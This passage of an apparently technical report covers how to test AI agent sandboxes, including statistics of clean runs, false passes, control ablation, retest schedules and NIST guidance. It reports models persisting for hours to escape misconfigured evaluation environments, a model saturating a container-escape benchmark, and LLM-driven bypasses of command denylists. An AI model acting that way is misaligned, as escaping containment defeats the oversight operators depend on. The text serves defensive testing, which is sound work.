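A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. For small, critical logic, such as the rule that a supervisor never gives a sandbox to a new job before checking the reset, a proof is worth more than many tests.

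Even much simpler analysis of the code can find faults that testing has missed. Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a program that looks for three patterns of bad error handling without running the software. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems whose developers already used other checking tools. If the developers of the five systems in the main study had used it and fixed what it found, they would have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures.

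But a proof applies only under its assumptions. Even if somebody had proved that the firewall in one of the misconfigured environments enforced its rules perfectly, the models would still have reached the internet, because the rules allowed it. Someone has to check that the running system matches the version, settings and hardware covered by the proof, and a hostile test is a direct way to do so. For most sandboxes a complete proof isn't available anyway, because, as Mareš and Blackham noted, it would have to cover the whole kernel.

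### Are years without an incident evidence?

Real use is more varied than any test suite, and a large operator sees a lot of it. DeepSeek runs 3 million sandboxes a day, so a fault that occurs in one sandbox in a million occurs about three times a day. If staff investigate each fault, their records may be better evidence than a small test suite.

A clean record is stronger evidence that a control works if the control was needed often and staff would have noticed a failure. Suppose an operator thinks the kill function, which stops runaway programs, is equally likely to be working or broken. Ten programs run away in one year. If the function is broken, staff have only a 10% chance of noticing each program that survives, because a stray process does little visible harm. The chance that they report no incidents all year is then 35% (0.9¹⁰), compared with 100% if the function works. A year without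 a reported incident therefore lowers the chance that the function is broken from 50% to 26%.

If no program ran away that year, the chance stays at 50%, no matter how many ordinary jobs the sandbox completed. The operator would learn more from a single hostile test with outside observation than from the whole year, because the tester counts the processes and so is almost certain to notice any that survive.

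The disclosures suggest that even well-funded companies can have a low chance of noticing an incident. The earliest known incident in Anthropic's evaluations happened in January 2026, and the company still missed it in its July review. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in Vercel Sandbox, but couldn't rule it out.

A clean record also covers only the programs a sandbox has already run, and many of those would have stopped at the first refused connection. In the Anthropic incidents, each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the models kept looking for other routes when they couldn't reach their intended targets. A sandbox may have run for years without incident and never have held a program that persistent.

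## What does a passed test suite prove, and when should it be run again?

A passed suite proves that one build of a sandbox, in one configuration, gave the expected response to each behaviour in the suite. It doesn't cover untested behaviours, or an attacker who tries something else when the first attempt fails. A pass also goes out of date, because any change to the sandbox or its host could alter the result.

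### What a pass covers

A test report should make clear how far its results apply. AI Engineer recommends recording the exact program image, the mounted folders, the identities, policies and limits in force, the runtime, the kernel or hypervisor, any connections to the host, and the test files. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece about joint security exercises, adds the date and a note of what was out of scope.

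For the program with three child processes and a ten-second limit, the claim might read, "Build 41 left none of this program's processes on the host at 17 or 20 seconds, in 300 runs on an otherwise idle machine. We did not test a busy machine or more than three child processes." The claim that build 41 stops runaway programs goes well beyond this evidence. If a test used a stand-in for the real attack, as several of SandboxEval's did, the claim should describe the stand-in.

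Controls that were on during the test may be off later. CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped its sandboxes, which have seven layers of controls, but notes that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. If a suite passes with all seven layers on, that is weak evidence about an experiment that runs with five.

### The rule of three

Some faults, such as a supervisor missing a new child process, appear only on some runs. Clean runs can't rule out such a fault, but they limit how common it can be.

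If the supervisor fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
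|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(The method that Li and colleagues used for their five runs gives about 4% for 100 runs, because it calculates a slightly different interval.)

The 1% for 300 runs is an upper limit on the true failure rate, which may be zero. If the rate were 1%, a tester would get 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time, and at a higher rate even less often.

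Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the sandbox needs the control. If one in a thousand (an invented share) of DeepSeek's 3 million daily sandboxes had to kill a runaway program, that rate would leave 30 such programs running every day.

It would take 3 million clean runs to show by repetition alone that the rate is below one in a million. At 20 seconds each, 300 runs take 100 minutes on one machine, while 3 million take nearly two years. The developers would do better to remove the cause of the fault long before then, for example by killing every process in the control group at once.

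#### Retries can hide timing faults

Many automated test systems rerun a failed test and report a pass if any attempt succeeds. This helps when a slow network causes the failure, but it hides the intermittent faults that repeated runs should find. If a supervisor misses a child process on 20% of runs, a test that allows two retries will report a failure only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

The tester should therefore count every attempt. One surviving process in 300 runs is a fault to investigate, and after the developers fix it, the count starts again from zero.

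#### Where repetition doesn't help

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the test. If a fault appears only on a busy host, 300 runs on an idle one will not detect it. A payload that always starts its child processes at the same point in a run may never hit the moment when the supervisor is vulnerable. The tester should therefore vary the timing at random and run some of the tests under load.

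Many faults don't depend on chance. Muku's raw launcher left a child process running after every shutdown, so one run was enough to expose the fault. In the canary example, the operator had forgotten to clear a package cache. A tester could have searched the temporary directory 300 times without finding what was left in the cache.

Repeated passes are also poor evidence against an attacker who searches for a weakness. The rule assumes that future programs resemble those already tested, but an attacker looks for one that doesn't. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system that tested denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent may not run. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the system tried them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 real denylists collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of workaround.

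Any of those lists might block the exact commands on it 300 times out of 300. These percentages don't apply to sandboxes in general, because a kernel limit is harder to bypass than a list of forbidden text. But Rashidi also found that none of the papers proposing ways to isolate agents had tested its own defence against this kind of search.

Marchand and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview saturated their public benchmark of models' ability to escape container sandboxes. Tests based on known weaknesses are therefore only a minimum.

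Unknown behaviours are a reason to test whether some layers still contain an agent when others fail. CrowdStrike filters shell commands and tool calls separately, and acknowledges that an agent would bypass both filters if it acted through a channel the company hadn't anticipated. It relies on network, virtual machine and kernel controls to contain the agent in that case. A tester can switch off both filters and check whether the remaining controls still block the forbidden actions, without having to guess which channel an agent might use.

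### How to detect a false pass

A false pass usually has one of three causes:

| Cause | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile code stopped too early | A missing library crashes the program on its first line | Confirm from outside that the harmful step began |
| Another control blocked it | A text filter rejects the command before it can reach the disk quota | Identify which control acted |
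| The sandbox graded itself | The supervisor reports "timed out" while child processes keep running | Check the result from the host |

To help with all three problems, the tester can switch off a single control in a disposable copy of the sandbox and run the suite again. The test for that control should now fail. If it still passes, it wasn't measuring the control. Programmers use a similar technique called mutation testing, in which they deliberately put small faults into a program to find out whether its tests detect them.

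#### Example: the wrong control gets the credit

Suppose a sandbox has a 1 GB disk quota and a text filter that rejects commands it recognises as disk-filling. A careless tester runs a payload that tries to write 2 GB and checks only that disk use stays below about 1 GB.

| Text filter | Disk quota | Peak disk use | Test result | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Almost nothing | Pass | Nothing about the quota |
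| On | Off | Almost nothing | Pass | The test doesn't depend on the quota |
| Off | Off | 2 GB | Fail | The payload works, and the test can fail |
| Off | On | About 1 GB | Pass | The quota works |

The second run shows that the first run's pass was false, because the test also passed without a quota, when it should have failed. Only the last two runs together show that the quota works.

For a sandbox with ten controls, switching them off one at a time takes ten extra runs of the suite. Switching off every possible pair would take another 45, so the tester should test only the pairs where both controls could block the same behaviour. The weakened copies of the sandbox need the same disposable outer machine as any other hostile test, and the tester should destroy them afterwards so nobody deploys one by mistake.

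#### System-call filters

Firecracker's system-call filter tests are a good pattern to copy. As AI Engineer describes them, they first make permitted system calls with permitted arguments, then change an argument that the filter restricts and expect a refusal. Because the same call has just worked, the filter's rule probably caused the refusal. The result covers only those calls and arguments, on the version tested.

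Debian's *test-seccomp.py* also includes runs with the filter off. The file belongs to bubblewrap, a Linux tool for building sandboxes. The test tries eight system calls with unusable arguments, so even a permitted call does no harm and fails with a predictable error. It then runs the same calls under several filters.

One filter returns "connection refused" for the calls it blocks. These calls would almost never produce that error themselves, so a tester who sees it can attribute it to the filter. Another filter returns "function not implemented", which is less distinctive. According to a comment in the file, a kernel that doesn't support one of the calls could return the same error.

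The file also passes damaged filter data to bubblewrap and checks that bubblewrap exits with an error. Sandbox suites should include this kind of test, because a tool that ignored a damaged filter would run the hostile code without a filter.

Skipped tests can also look like passes to anyone who checks only the exit code. If a required Python module is missing, the bubblewrap file prints a notice that it is skipping the tests, then exits with the code for success.

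QEMU's *seccomp*, a change that added filter tests to the virtual machine program, skips all of those tests if another system-call filter is already active. This is sensible because developers may build QEMU inside a container, whose own filter could block a call that QEMU's filter missed. But a team that always builds in such containers would never run the tests. A suite should therefore report how many tests it skipped, and a release should wait if any of them was essential.

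### When to run the suite again

Operators should rerun the suite after any change that could affect how the sandbox limits, stops, cleans or records code. If time is short, the type of change determines which tests to run first.

| What changed | How it could invalidate a pass | Tests to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Limits, filters and log recorders may behave differently | Resource limits, termination and log bursts |
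| Runtime | It may apply the same settings differently | Every limit, and a check that invalid settings prevent start-up |
| Image | A new service may survive a reset, or a missing library may crash the payload | Cleanup, and runs with a control switched off |
| Policy | A new rule may open a route or block ordinary work | Network and file access, both permitted and forbidden |
| Supervisor | It contains the code for termination, cleanup and alerts | The whole suite |
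| Agent's tools | A new tool may bypass existing controls | New tests for that tool, then the whole suite |
| Model | It may produce behaviours that the suite doesn't include | A review of the suite, followed by any new tests |

CrowdStrike won't approve an agent with a new way to act until there is a control for it. When operators add a control for a new tool, they should also add a hostile test of that control.

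Changing the model will not change the old suite's results, because hostile tests send code directly to the supervisor. But the suite may become less representative of the code that the sandbox will have to run, since a newer model might work for longer, start more processes or keep trying after a refusal. Before deployment, the team can run the new model on ordinary tasks in a closed environment, look for behaviours that the suite does not cover and write tests for them.

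#### Changes that nobody announces

Developers often set up a suite to run only when someone changes the sandbox's code, so it doesn't run after an automatic kernel update, a change by a cloud provider or a mistake in a partner's network.

A supervisor can detect some of these changes at start-up by comparing the kernel version, image, policy and runtime with those recorded when the suite last passed, and it can request a new run if anything differs. But it can't detect a change to a firewall that it doesn't know about, so the suite also needs to run on a fixed schedule. The earlier calculation of how often a kill function would be broken when needed shows how much the interval between runs matters.

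#### Quick tests and larger exercises

Running everything after every small edit would be slow, and developers would soon look for ways to avoid it. A reasonable division is:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every code change | Each resource limit once, the three-children program, one canary in each place, a short log test and the permitted cases |
| Before each evaluation of a model | Attempts to reach an outside server from every machine the agent can use |
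| Every night | Hundreds of repetitions of timing tests, bursts of log activity and cancellation at each stage of start-up |
| Every month, and after major changes | Runs with one control switched off, supervisor crashes and power cuts |
| A few times a year | Alert drills with the staff on duty, and a search for new weaknesses by skilled people or AI models |

The quick tests have clear verdicts and need no human attention unless one fails. Exercises depend more on judgement and cost more. Frequent alert drills would also teach staff to assume that every alert is a drill. When an exercise finds a new weakness, the team should turn it into a fixed test if it can, so that later code changes can't bring the weakness back unnoticed.

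The operator should decide in advance what happens when a test fails. For example, if the kill test fails overnight, the supervisor could stop accepting new jobs until someone investigates. Without such a rule, the sandbox might keep running hostile code all night before anyone reads the test report.

### What standards and official guidance ask for

#### SI-6, a requirement for some systems

The closest formal requirement is SI-6, a control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of security measures. (SI here stands for "System and Information Integrity".) According to myctrl.tools' *SI-6 Security And Privacy Function Verification*, which reproduces the text, the organisation must:

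- verify that its chosen security and privacy functions operate correctly
- do so at chosen moments in the system's operation, on an authorised user's command or at a chosen frequency
- alert chosen people when a verification test fails
- shut down the system, restart it or take another chosen action when it discovers an anomaly

According to Open Security Architecture, the moments NIST has in mind are start-up, restart, shutdown and abort. Shutdown and abort matter most to a sandbox's termination and cleanup, and ordinary tests are most likely to neglect them.

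*SI-6*, a guide by the security company UpGuard, says the control is mandatory for organisations under NIST's high baseline, the controls for systems where a failure would do the most harm. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets some of the details that the control leaves open. Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification* lists them as verification at start-up or restart, on command and at least monthly, with alerts to system administrators and security staff.

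SI-6 lets each organisation choose which functions to verify, so it doesn't name termination, cleanup or logging. An operator could list all three and meet the requirement by running a suite of hostile code, or, if no assessor objected, leave them out and test only logins and encryption.

#### NIST's guidance on agents

NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned sets of controls, called overlays, for single agents and groups of agents. As of August 2026, the latest update on NIST's project page was a January outline about predictive AI rather than agents.

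On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more specific advice, listing ten practices for handling incidents during agent training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms that they are voluntary.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise operators to have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. Operators should use AI systems for this only where actions outside the intended scope couldn't harm critical systems. They should also attack their monitors. Before restarting agents, they should check that monitors, logging, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work.

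That list includes logging and shutdown, but not cleanup. The closest advice is in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which reports that the practices call for single-use infrastructure and restrictions on how code can relaunch itself or regain access later. Using each environment only once removes the risk of warm reuse, but the operator still has to check that files, credentials and snapshots are gone.

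The practices also leave a gap in monitoring. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that the practices cover the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses. A log test based only on those four areas could pass and still miss an upload like the one from Claude Cowork, which went to a normal destination but used the wrong account.

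#### OWASP and practical guides

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, has a Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications. Rashidi notes that the list includes unbounded resource consumption and excessive agency. The risk of unbounded consumption gives developers a reason to test termination, but naming a risk doesn't specify a test for it.

AI Engineer's guide is more detailed than the official documents about what to try. Its checks cover seven guarantees a sandbox might provide, but logging isn't among them. The checks include looking for processes that survive a cancellation and planting canaries to detect leaks between tenants.

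| Source | Status | Termination | Cleanup | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-6 | Required under NIST's high baseline | If the organisation chooses it | If the organisation chooses it | If the organisation chooses it |
| October 2026 practices | Voluntary | Check shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents | Use single-use infrastructure and restrict persistence | Check logging before restarting agents |
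| AI Engineer | Teaching material | Look for surviving processes | Use canaries between tenants | No separate test |

NIST's plans go beyond the October practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update the agency's main incident-response guide, produce related guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, and study how monitoring and logging need to change. For now, operators who want all three duties tested have to write that requirement themselves.
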